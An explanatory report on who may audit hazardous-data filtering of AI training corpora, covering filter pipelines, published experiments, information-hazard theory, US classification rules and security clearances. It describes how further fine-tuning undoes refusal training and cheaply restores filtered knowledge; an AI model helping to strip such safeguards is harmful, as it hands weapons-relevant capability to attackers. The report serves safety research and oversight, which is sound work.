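# Who may audit weapons-relevant AI training data, and how auditors should handle it

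## What an auditor of hazardous-data filtering has to check

Some AI developers remove text from their training data if it could help someone build a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. This practice, called hazardous-data filtering, aims to keep that information out of the finished model, so that a determined user can extract less of it. An outside auditor, with access to evidence the developer does not publish, checks whether the developer removed the text as claimed and whether the removal worked. Part of that evidence is the dangerous text itself, so the auditor may have to handle it.

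A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets most of its knowledge during pretraining. The developer assembles a corpus of training text, mostly web pages, along with scientific papers, reference works and computer code. A program then uses the corpus to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples, then shapes how the model behaves. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but the models tend to retain the underlying knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier tests in which a few hundred further training steps, or fewer, undid such safeguards.

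The training corpus matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some kinds of data contribute far more than others to dangerous capabilities. Virology papers, for instance, might make a model more useful for harmful biology. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, alter and run, because the developer can neither recall them nor watch what people do with them. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

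Developers' public claims about filtering are short. OpenAI wrote of one open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and copyright worries. *Deep Ignorance*, which she co-wrote, surveyed what developers had disclosed by mid-2025 and found that none had given a precise account of what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had judged the result.

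### How a filter works

A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read in full, so software sorts the documents, usually first with a keyword list and then with a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used 409,935,485 documents for the main phase of pretraining, even though they did not intend their model to rival commercial ones.

Their own pipeline is the best documented. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had picked out as close to biological-weapons topics, and pruning reduced the list to 6,178 terms. A program then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two stayed in without further review, which accounted for 91.58% of the main corpus. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples to tell the worrying papers from ordinary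 biology and prose. The classifier estimates the probability that each document is the kind of text the filter targets, and the filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. A hospital leaflet might contain two listed terms and reach the classifier, which should let it through. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The documents that a filter takes out form the removed set, and those it leaves in for training form the retained set. A hazardous document in the retained set is a missed document.

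An auditor has to check the classifier's threshold, and whether the classifier ran at all, because both affect how much data is removed. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* used no classifier and removed every document with two listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller collection used for the last phase of pretraining. Adding the classifier for that last phase reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. With the classifier on throughout and a much looser threshold, the shares were 0.94% and 2.02%. A developer could use any of these filters and truthfully write that it had filtered its data for biological hazards, although the strictest removes about nine times as much of the main corpus as the loosest.

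### What filtering has achieved in experiments

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed test by a frontier developer, meaning a company whose models are at or near the state of the art. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, worked on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models from scratch in pairs, one on an unfiltered corpus and its twin on a filtered corpus with the same number of examples, so that any gap in scores would come from the content of the text and not its quantity. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing earns 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. The headline figure of a 33% reduction counts only the part of the score above chance:

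1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The drop in hazardous knowledge is 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than the error bars. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much a filter would remove from a flagship model.

The way the team chose its filter is more instructive for an auditor. They had no labelled documents for comparing candidate classifiers, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. A large model working from written instructions performed best on these synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines how much a classifier catches with how often its flags are right, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model took too much compute to run over an entire corpus, so the team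 tried combining the two models in a two-step filter. Scores on the hazardous-knowledge test then rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and they settled on the small classifier alone. The near-perfect score on synthetic documents did not predict the filter's effect on the corpus, so an auditor would be wrong to accept such a score as proof that a filter works.

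*Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute, studied how durable the effects of filtering are. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then gave them a multiple-choice test of biology close to weapons topics. The test left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The unfiltered model scored 42.97%, the model with the strictest filter scored 35.37%, and a version that used a classifier in the last phase of training scored 33.99%. In a harder format, where the model could not compare the answers side by side, the strictest filter lowered the score from 36.34% to 24.44%, which is no better than guessing. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge.

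The team then attacked their own models by training them further on papers close to biological-weapons topics. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on, since the papers and test questions they borrowed for the project had cost over $200,000 to put together. They also found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information placed in its prompt, for example by a web-search tool. A product could therefore be unsafe even if an audit found no problem with its filter.

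*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left performance on other proteins largely intact, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the removed protein families restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even at the largest size. The team estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

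That proviso matters most for weapons-related prose. Viral sequences are largely public, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably leave out the cost of gathering them. Weapons-related prose takes expertise to find and sort, and anyone who obtains a developer's removed set is spared much of that work. Consistent with this, O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed set "in an abundance of caution", and Maiwald and colleagues withheld the model weights, the data and the fine-tuning code.

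The protein study is limited because the team trained each model only once, used a single model design, and measured skill at prediction tasks rather than the ability to do harm. Where a filter covered only some groups of viruses, the models lost skill mostly on those groups. This matters to auditors because, if language models behave likewise, a filter with too narrow a target will leave knowledge of neighbouring subjects in the model even when the filter works as designed.

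### What makes a check an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For frontier AI, the paper adds that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit includes verification, which confirms particular claims (for example, that a given filter ran over a given corpus), and evaluation, which measures the quality of what is being audited. The paper warns that verification is of little use when a company claims little, and a one-sentence statement in a model's documentation is close to that case.

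By this definition, a developer's own test is not an audit, however careful it is. At Anthropic, the same team designed the filter, generated the documents used to score it, and read samples of the flagged text, which they judged to be the kind of material they had meant to remove. They may well be right, but nobody without a stake in the result has checked. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal audit as a function inside the company that reports directly to the board, which gives auditors some independence from the engineers, though they still work for the company. An outside laboratory that questions the finished model is independent, but if it sees only the model's answers, it learns about the filter indirectly at best.

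In principle, an auditor could test a filter as the research teams did, by training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data and comparing scores. But a developer is unlikely to train a second flagship model for an audit. Pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* ran under a computing contract worth $476,000, and its models were far behind the frontier. Without an unfiltered model for comparison, a low score on a hazardous-knowledge test could reflect the filter, refusal training or lack of ability, so the auditor has to examine the data itself.

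No public audit of a frontier developer's hazardous-data filter is known as of early December 2026. The evidence is thin. One search each of preprints, the web and the news on 4 December found nothing, but an audit under a confidentiality agreement would not have shown up. The lack of public audits is consistent with the general state of AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice on the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, notes that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

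### What an auditor could ask to see

A filter leaves behind more evidence than the corpus alone.

| Object | What it contains | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Retained set | The documents on which the developer trained the model | Whether hazardous text remains, and roughly how much |
| Removed set | The documents that the filter took out | Whether the filter took the right ones, and how much harmless science went with them |
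| Filter code and classifier | The keyword list, the classifier's weights, the threshold | How the filter treats any document the auditor feeds it |
| Labelling instructions | The written definition of harmful text, with the examples used to train the classifier | What the developer was aiming at, and whether it left out a field |
| Logs | Which version of the filter ran over which files, with what settings and counts | Whether the filter ran on the corpus that produced this particular model |

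An audit may need the logs more than any other item. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has shown everything relevant. A developer could hand over a clean retained set that was not the one it trained on, or that left out a later batch of scientific papers. An auditor could detect this only with records that tie the files to the training run.

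Existing proposals for outside access cover part of what an auditor needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a long table, which it acknowledges is incomplete, of things a company might open to an auditor. The table includes training-data summaries and training documentation, but not the documents that a filter removed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) comes closer. It covers the criteria for including and excluding data, the filtering steps, and controlled querying, in which an evaluator queries datasets without holding a copy. Someone who wants to collect hazardous text could also use the filter code to find it, even though the code seems harmless compared with the removed documents.

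### What remains, and what went

To check whether a filter worked, an auditor has to search the retained set, which is almost all harmless, for any remaining hazardous text. The auditor also has to examine the removed set, where the hazard is concentrated, to see whether the filter removed the right documents.

An auditor can estimate a filter's precision, the share of removed documents that deserved removal, from the removed set alone. Estimating recall, the share of all hazardous documents that the filter caught, also requires checking the retained set for documents it missed. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had recall of about 98% on both of the team's test collections, and precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other. But worrying papers made up more than a third of the fuller collection and are surely much rarer on the web, so precision would probably be lower there.

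Suppose, for illustration, that one document in a thousand in that main corpus were truly on the target subject, or about 410,000 in all. A filter with 98% recall would miss about 8,200 of them, or about one in 46,000 of the 375 million documents retained. An auditor who read 10,000 retained documents at random would have roughly a four-in-five chance of finding none, and might report in good faith that the set looked clean. The removed set, at the strictest setting, would hold the other 402,000 among 34.5 million documents, or about one in 86. Most of it would still be harmless biology, but target documents would be about five hundred times as common as in the retained set. If a more precise filter removed only 0.94% of the corpus and still caught nearly all the hazardous text, the proportion would approach one in nine. A filter that spares more harmless text therefore produces a removed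 set that is more dangerous for anyone who has to open it.

Anthropic's manual review covered flagged documents, so it is evidence about precision but not recall. Recall is probably the bigger problem. In a blog summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the EleutherAI team says it was surprised that the models lost so little general knowledge when the keyword list removed so much text, and that it now leans towards seeing under-filtering as the more common concern. The retained set is therefore more important to check, as well as safer. Reading it at random will not find much, so an auditor needs a guided search, perhaps starting with documents that the keyword list flagged and the classifier then cleared. Guiding that search requires knowing what hazardous text looks like, which people mostly learn from the removed set, the labelled examples, or a career in the field.

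An outsider who takes on the work therefore needs competence, permission and the developer's trust. Competence matters because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context. A paper that alarms a layman may be routine to a virologist, or the reverse. Even an auditor who understands the material may have no legal right to see it, or no agreement from the developer. The auditor must also be trusted with the knowledge afterwards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests reserving the riskiest reports for evaluators with strong security, or binding evaluators with non-disclosure agreements. Either is easier to arrange for a short visit than for an evaluator who works inside the company for months.

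## What makes a training document an information hazard

Any danger in a removed set comes from what a reader might learn from it and then do. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm. Because possible spread counts, the definition covers text that sits unread on a developer's server. It excludes a fake recipe for a nerve agent, since the information is false, but a filter would probably remove the recipe anyway because it uses the same technical terms as a real one.

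Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of his forms are likely to appear in training text. A data hazard is specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general notion that is dangerous even without the detail, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out potent information that was already public, which narrows an attacker's search through countless possible methods. A template hazard is an example that others can copy, such as how an organisation is run. Data hazards would mostly be in scientific papers and manuals, and attention hazards in news and policy reports. A history of an old weapons programme could be a template hazard even if it contained no technical detail.

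Keyword filters are best at catching data hazards. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of technical terms, and nearly all the expert-labelled documents behind their classifier were scientific papers, so an essay that explained a dangerous idea in everyday words might get past both the filter and the classifier. The team tried to reduce this weakness by having a model rewrite every worrying paper three times, in forms such as a lecture transcript, an exam or an article, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the subject outside scientific papers.

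Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied Bostrom's idea to the life sciences, where they think information is overtaking physical samples as the main security concern. They doubt that anyone could draw up a blacklist of purely harmful biology. A finding about how a common medicine works might help someone adapt a pathogen to resist it, and an alarming finding might prompt a new defence. They see a "fuzzy penumbra" of intermediate hazard between the clearly safe and the clearly dangerous, and a filter has to draw a sharp line somewhere within it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to decide where that line should go, and used an existing test of biological knowledge as their target. An auditor can therefore find that a filter met its target and still doubt that the target was appropriate.

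### Hazardous, classified, confidential and illegal

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include a company's risk of losing a trade secret, which he calls an intellectual property hazard. Hazardous-data filtering needs a narrower definition, limited to text that could help someone cause serious harm with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. Other labels that restrict who may see a document are easy to confuse with this one.

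| Label | What earns a text the label | A case that earns this label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard (narrow sense) | It could help someone build or use a weapon | A university virologist's published paper on how a virus escapes a vaccine |
| Classified information | An authorised official has decided that disclosure would damage national security | An embassy's assessment of another country's position on fishing quotas |
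| Trade secret | It gives its owner an edge because competitors do not have it | The formula for a soft drink |
| Personal data | It concerns an identifiable person | A tennis club's list of members and their addresses |
| Illegal to possess | The law makes it an offence to hold the material | A computer-generated indecent image of a child, in the United Kingdom |

All five labels can apply to one document. Suppose a thief takes a file from a contractor that makes parts for nuclear weapons. The file might contain a hazardous design that is also classified, the contractor's private manufacturing methods, and its engineers' home addresses. (US law has a separate category, Restricted Data, for nuclear weapons information.) Anyone who keeps the file without permission may also be committing an offence.

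A text is hazardous because of what it could enable, but it is classified only if an official decides to classify it. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which no later order appears to have replaced, sets the rules for that decision. An official may classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear link to national security. A privately funded virology paper can therefore be very hazardous and still be unclassified, while the note on fishing quotas can be classified even though it isn't hazardous in the narrow sense.

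The word "confidential" adds confusion because it has two meanings. In the US classification system, Confidential is the lowest of three levels and covers information whose disclosure would cause damage. Above it are Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A developer that calls its filter settings confidential usually means only that staff and contractors have promised not to disclose them. An auditor can satisfy that developer by signing an agreement, but access to classified files requires more than a signed agreement.

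### How public text can still be hazardous

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the part they removed from their training corpus, even though they had built most of the corpus from a web collection that other researchers had already published. A sceptic could question whether any of this material is dangerous to see, since most of a training corpus comes from the public web and anybody might have found the same pages with a search engine.

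Lewis and colleagues supply the test that this objection calls for. In their view, information is high-risk only if it provides a significant capacity to cause harm "over what is already widely available". This extra capacity is uplift, and it gives a way to define the hazard that a text adds:

added hazard = harm a person could do with the text − harm the same person could do with what they would have found anyway

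The difference is close to zero for a page at the top of an ordinary search. It can be large for an obscure page, even a public one, because the second term covers only what a person would have found, which is much less than everything they could have found.

Whether a document is hazardous also depends on who reads it. According to Lewis and colleagues, a few highly sophisticated adversaries probably know the easy discoveries already, or will make them again, so sharing those discoveries adds little risk. The same disclosure is riskier when there are many unskilled adversaries, because many of them would never rediscover the information themselves. But people without money, equipment or practical skill may be unable to use what they read. The uplift from a public document should therefore be greatest for someone who can use it but is unlikely to find it. AI developers have tended to worry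 about less skilled people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Public text can become more hazardous through selection, labelling, translation or the restoration of deleted pages. For example, O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of 24,453 papers that experts had selected from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. The people who assembled the collection share it only with registered users, a restriction that makes little sense unless the selection itself has value.

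Labels add hazard because a reader or a model can learn from them what the data mean. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of control for biological data, from BDL-0 (no restrictions) to BDL-4. Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals or people belong in BDL-1, but sequences annotated with what they do can move to BDL-3 if the viruses come from families likely to cause disease in humans. A classifier's score is a much cruder annotation, but a reader can still use it to find the documents the classifier rated most worrying.

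Bloomfield and colleagues stress that their tiers are preliminary, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also treats them as a proposal. Some existing models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will spread, and if that approach keeps working, annotation may matter less than the tiers imply. The definitions are also hard to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policy for having scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define their own tiers and leave a more objective definition to a future expert board. Their scheme would govern only newly created data, which is a partial concession to the sceptic, since controls work best on data that nobody has published yet.

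Translation can let many more people use a text, most obviously when a manual is in a language its likely misusers do not read. Technical jargon is a similar barrier. Lewis and colleagues mention it as a mild form of protection, because professional scientists can follow it while others struggle. The 45,801 rewrites that O'Brien and colleagues generated for their classifier may have lowered that barrier. It is unknown whether the new versions are easier to follow, but a lecture is usually easier to follow than a journal article. An auditor should therefore not assume that a classifier's labelled examples contain only what journals had already published.

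Deleted pages can survive in a corpus because a web crawler, the program that gathers pages, copies them on a particular day. If a laboratory later takes down a protocol, the copy remains. A searcher no longer finds the page, so the second term of the formula falls and the copy adds more hazard than before, although its text is the same. The effect is smaller if public web archives also kept the page.

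### Compilation and the removed set

Selection matters most when somebody gathers many documents in one place. Officials who handle government secrets have argued for decades about whether a collection can be more sensitive than its contents, a problem they call compilation. Under section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's classification order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship". However large the compilation, that association must itself meet the normal standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it.

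The clause goes against an older view, set out in detail in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992. On this view, if a compilation is truly secret, at least one of its parts should have been classified, because otherwise an adversary can collect the parts. The chapter makes an exception for compilations to which an expert has added something, by choosing the reliable items or commenting on them. Similarly, trade secret law protects a combination of well-known shop practices only if the combination is unique and gives its owner a competitive advantage.

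American courts have struggled with the same problem. A newspaper reporter once asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Army rules then treated any single unit's rating as unclassified, and a trial court ordered the Army to release the list, reasoning that 168 people could have asked for one rating each. In 1982 an appeals court reversed the decision, accepting that the full list was more sensitive than the individual ratings. Under an earlier order with an identical clause, the Navy also told its classifiers to pay closer attention to compilations, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy.

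A developer's removed set is unlikely to be classified, however hazardous it is, because the government does not normally own or control it. But if a developer with a government contract or grant produces information that it believes needs classification, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Items that are harmless separately can be hazardous together when they depend on one another. Suppose a method has five necessary steps, each described in a different paper, and a reader starts out knowing none of them. Any one paper gives that reader no new ability, but all five give the whole method. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle, in which a piece becomes more hazardous as the other pieces become known, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. One argument in the 1992 chapter on classification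 is that disclosing any number of unclassified items does no damage because disclosing each one does none, but this fails when the items depend on one another.

The chapter also concludes that officials should not classify a collection simply because it took great effort to assemble, unless the work needed expertise. That rule may be sensible for secrecy law, but it is unsuitable for assessing uplift. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can substitute for other resources, and a collection that saves an attacker a year of reading has helped even if it contains no new facts.

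A removed set indirectly reflects expert judgement, because software assembles it by matching words, but experts chose the papers from which the keyword list and the classifier were built. In the earlier illustration, though, only about one document in 86 from the strictest filter was on the target subject, so somebody who stole that set would still have a lot of sorting to do. Classifier scores would spare them much of that work, which makes the same documents more hazardous ranked by score than in random order. An auditor who only wants to estimate precision could therefore ask for a random sample without the scores.

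The hazard also depends on who wrote the labels. The chapter quotes US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that a compilation of unclassified facts may become classified because it represents an official evaluation or because its completeness is sensitive. A removed set based on a graduate student's guesses discloses little of that kind, but one labeled by a government weapons laboratory would also show which public documents the laboratory considers accurate and important.

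### Four test cases

The definition of added hazard is only useful if it sorts real documents sensibly, and a well-known virology paper from 2001 is a good first test. Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary form. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that somebody could make smallpox escape its vaccine in the same way. As Lewis and colleagues recount, the Australian government judged it safer to publish, partly because another laboratory might otherwise produce the same result by accident. Other scientists at the same institution thought the result was predictable, and some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues think the paper supplies a large part of the information needed to do something very dangerous.

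The paper was an information hazard when it appeared. The debate made it famous, so another copy in a removed set now adds little for anyone who already knows of it. For other people, the remaining hazard is mostly an attention hazard, because the set singles the paper out. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes the same problem with a later paper on horsepox, another relative of smallpox. Scientists published a method, and media coverage then spelled out the implications for everyone else. A filter that removed the horsepox paper and kept the coverage would leave part of the hazard in the retained set.

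Experts can also misjudge a hazard. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed. Lewis and colleagues still think that uncertainty usually calls for caution, because underestimating a hazard is the worse mistake, but the case shows why a "hazardous" label should stay open to revision.

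A leaked document can be classified without being hazardous. WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified US Defense Department documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. A leak does not automatically declassify a document, so it remains classified on a public website and in any corpus that copied it. Whether it adds hazard depends on its content. A routine supply report would not help anyone build a weapon, though a cleared official would still have to treat it as secret. A weapons design would be both classified and hazardous. A filter aimed at hazard would be right to keep the supply report, so an auditor reading the retained set could come across classified text.

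The hazard of a write-up about a software flaw depends mostly on its date. Before a fix exists, precise instructions for exploiting the flaw threaten everyone who runs the program. The same instructions don't work on a machine that has the fix, or patch. A published patch still has to be installed, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a US order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate both the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The added hazard therefore shrinks as users update, but it may never reach zero, because some users never update and because an old write-up can teach a reader how to look for similar mistakes in other programs.

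A list of filter keywords is the least obvious case. O'Brien and colleagues evidently thought theirs was fairly harmless, since they printed a random sample of 100 terms. Much of the sample is ordinary laboratory vocabulary. A term needed only 40% of its occurrences to come from the worrying papers to get onto the list, so many listed terms are also common in general biology. Such a list is barely a data hazard, but it could still be an attention hazard, especially if the terms came from people with secret knowledge, because it would show what they consider important. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can backfire, since an adversary may conclude that whatever somebody is hiding must be valuable. A developer may have good reason to keep a keyword list from people who want to evade the filter, but that doesn't mean the terms are dangerous.

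### How the fields differ

Lack of information is a bigger obstacle for some weapons than for others. Lewis and colleagues write that even with perfect knowledge, only large organisations on the scale of a state could build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. They place biology in between because, depending on the project, it can also be limited by money, time, equipment, and the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Chemistry probably belongs there too, since a person with a correct method still needs materials and the skill to handle them safely. A leaked nuclear design would therefore be almost no help to most readers but could greatly help a hostile government, while a working cyber exploit could help almost anyone who obtained it.

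The fields also differ in how long the information stays useful. Cyber details often lose much of their value once users install a patch. Chemistry has no equivalent fix, so a synthesis that worked fifty years ago still works. Biological methods last as well, although a new vaccine or drug can reduce a particular threat. Biological information can also become more hazardous with age. Lewis and colleagues note that published genomes matter more as it becomes easier to build an organism from its sequence. US classification rules reflect how long weapons knowledge lasts. Most secrets must have a declassification date within 25 years, but officials may set a later one for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

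Cyber training data is hard to filter, even though its details soon go out of date. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, far outpace humans at finding and exploiting new flaws. If that ability comes largely from general skill with code, removing write-ups of old flaws will not eliminate it, and a filter strict enough to eliminate it would also remove much of the ordinary programming text that makes the model useful.

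The difference in lifespan also affects the auditor. After a few years of software updates, exploit write-ups sampled from a removed set may be nearly useless to an attacker, while virology papers sampled on the same day could be more dangerous than when the auditor first read them.

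## What a security clearance permits and what it shows

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. An auditor does not need one just to open a removed set, because the set belongs to a company and is mostly unclassified. However, some of the knowledge an auditor might use to judge the set is secret, and the government shares it only with people it has cleared. A developer might also take a clearance as a sign that an auditor can be trusted with hazardous text of any kind.

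### How a person gets a clearance

Nobody can apply for a US clearance on their own. According to RAND, a research organisation, vetting begins when a government agency hires someone as an employee or contractor. If the job requires a clearance, the applicant also needs a sponsor. An auditor hired directly by a developer has no obvious sponsor.

The applicant completes a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for the higher levels, interview the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator then weighs the findings and decides whether the person is eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the US Defense Department, is responsible for 85% of these decisions, according to its 2025 fact sheet *Personnel Vetting*.

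Under Executive Order 13526, the Obama administration's classification order, a person may see classified information only if they are eligible for access, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The agreement creates a duty of silence that continues after the job ends. To establish a need to know, an agency must separately determine that the person requires particular information to carry out, or help with, a lawful government function. A private check of a company's claim is not obviously a government function. A cleared consultant who may read a secret file for an agency could therefore have no right to see it for an audit, unless an agency had commissioned the audit.

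The checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every few years, but now rely mostly on continuous vetting. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform across the US government, describes this as a mixture of automated record checks, information from the person's agency, and further investigation when time or events call for it. DCSA retired the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. The new system finds problems sooner, but somebody has to resolve each alert, and the backlog of investigations triggered by alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Contractors told DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new contract, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared staff.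 An evaluator moving between developers could get stuck in the same way.

### What each level opens

The three US levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, apply to people as well as documents. The United Kingdom uses different names for its checks on people and its document levels. The Security Check (SC) gives routine access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET. Developed Vetting (DV) gives regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET. It adds a long personal interview, a closer review of the applicant's finances, and conversations with referees.

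The United States has separate rules for nuclear weapons information. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review documents, traces them to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. This category covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

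Information that meets this definition is classified from the moment it exists. Unlike an ordinary secret, it need not belong to the government or be classified by an official. Lawyers call it "born secret", although no court has finally settled how far this rule binds a private author. Restricted Data never becomes public merely because time has passed, and only Department of Energy reviewers can declassify a document that contains it.

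The Department of Energy calls its clearances Q and L. The Defense Department uses its ordinary clearances but requires an extra approval for access to Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information (CNWDI).

| Access | Highest ordinary secrets it opens | Restricted Data it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Top Secret | Top Secret, Secret and Confidential |
| L | Secret | Confidential only |
| Top Secret (Defense Department) | Top Secret | Top Secret, Secret and Confidential, with CNWDI approval |
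| Secret (Defense Department) | Secret | Secret and Confidential, with CNWDI approval |
| Confidential (Defense Department) | Confidential | None |

All of this access also depends on a need to know. An auditor with L access could read an ordinary Secret report but be barred from a Secret document about weapon design. The Defense Department route also requires a final clearance, so the interim clearances that let many people start work early do not count. The word "cleared" therefore doesn't adequately describe an auditor's access to nuclear secrets without the type of clearance and the subject.

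The booklet also describes a less sensitive category, Formerly Restricted Data, which deals mainly with the military use of nuclear weapons. Despite the name, this information is still classified, but an ordinary clearance of the right level is enough to see it. Congress created the category in 1954 because soldiers changed posts too often for the slow Q process.

### Citizenship, ownership and premises

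The United States normally clears only its own citizens. A foreign specialist can sometimes get a limited authorisation for a particular task, but not for Top Secret information. British departments usually expect an applicant to have lived in the country for about five years for SC and ten for DV. These rules complicate AI auditing because several of the best-known evaluators work at the AI Security Institute in London, while several of the largest developers are American. Governments can share secrets under treaty, including nuclear ones. For example, the Department of Energy's booklet lists a British marking, ATOMIC, for documents that contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. But a private auditing firm cannot simply join an agreement between governments.

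An auditing firm would need a facility clearance in addition to clearances for its staff. A US company can get one only if it has a contract that requires access to classified information. Officials check its senior managers and whether foreign owners, lenders or customers could influence it. A company under foreign control may have to hand its classified work to a separate board of US citizens. If the firm will keep classified information on its own premises, officials must also approve the storage.

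Suppose a cleared auditor wanted to compare a developer's corpus with a secret description of a weapon component. Under the rules about premises, the auditor could not bring the description into the developer's ordinary office or type any part of it into the developer's search tool. The developer would have to send a copy of the corpus to an approved facility or build one itself.

### How long it takes

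Estimates of how long a Top Secret clearance takes range from about five to eight months. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average of 148 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 85 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret. These averages are for January to March 2026, exclude the slowest tenth of cases, and cover the time from the agency's first request for information to the recorded decision. The council's goals are 75 days for high-risk cases and 40 days for moderate-risk cases.

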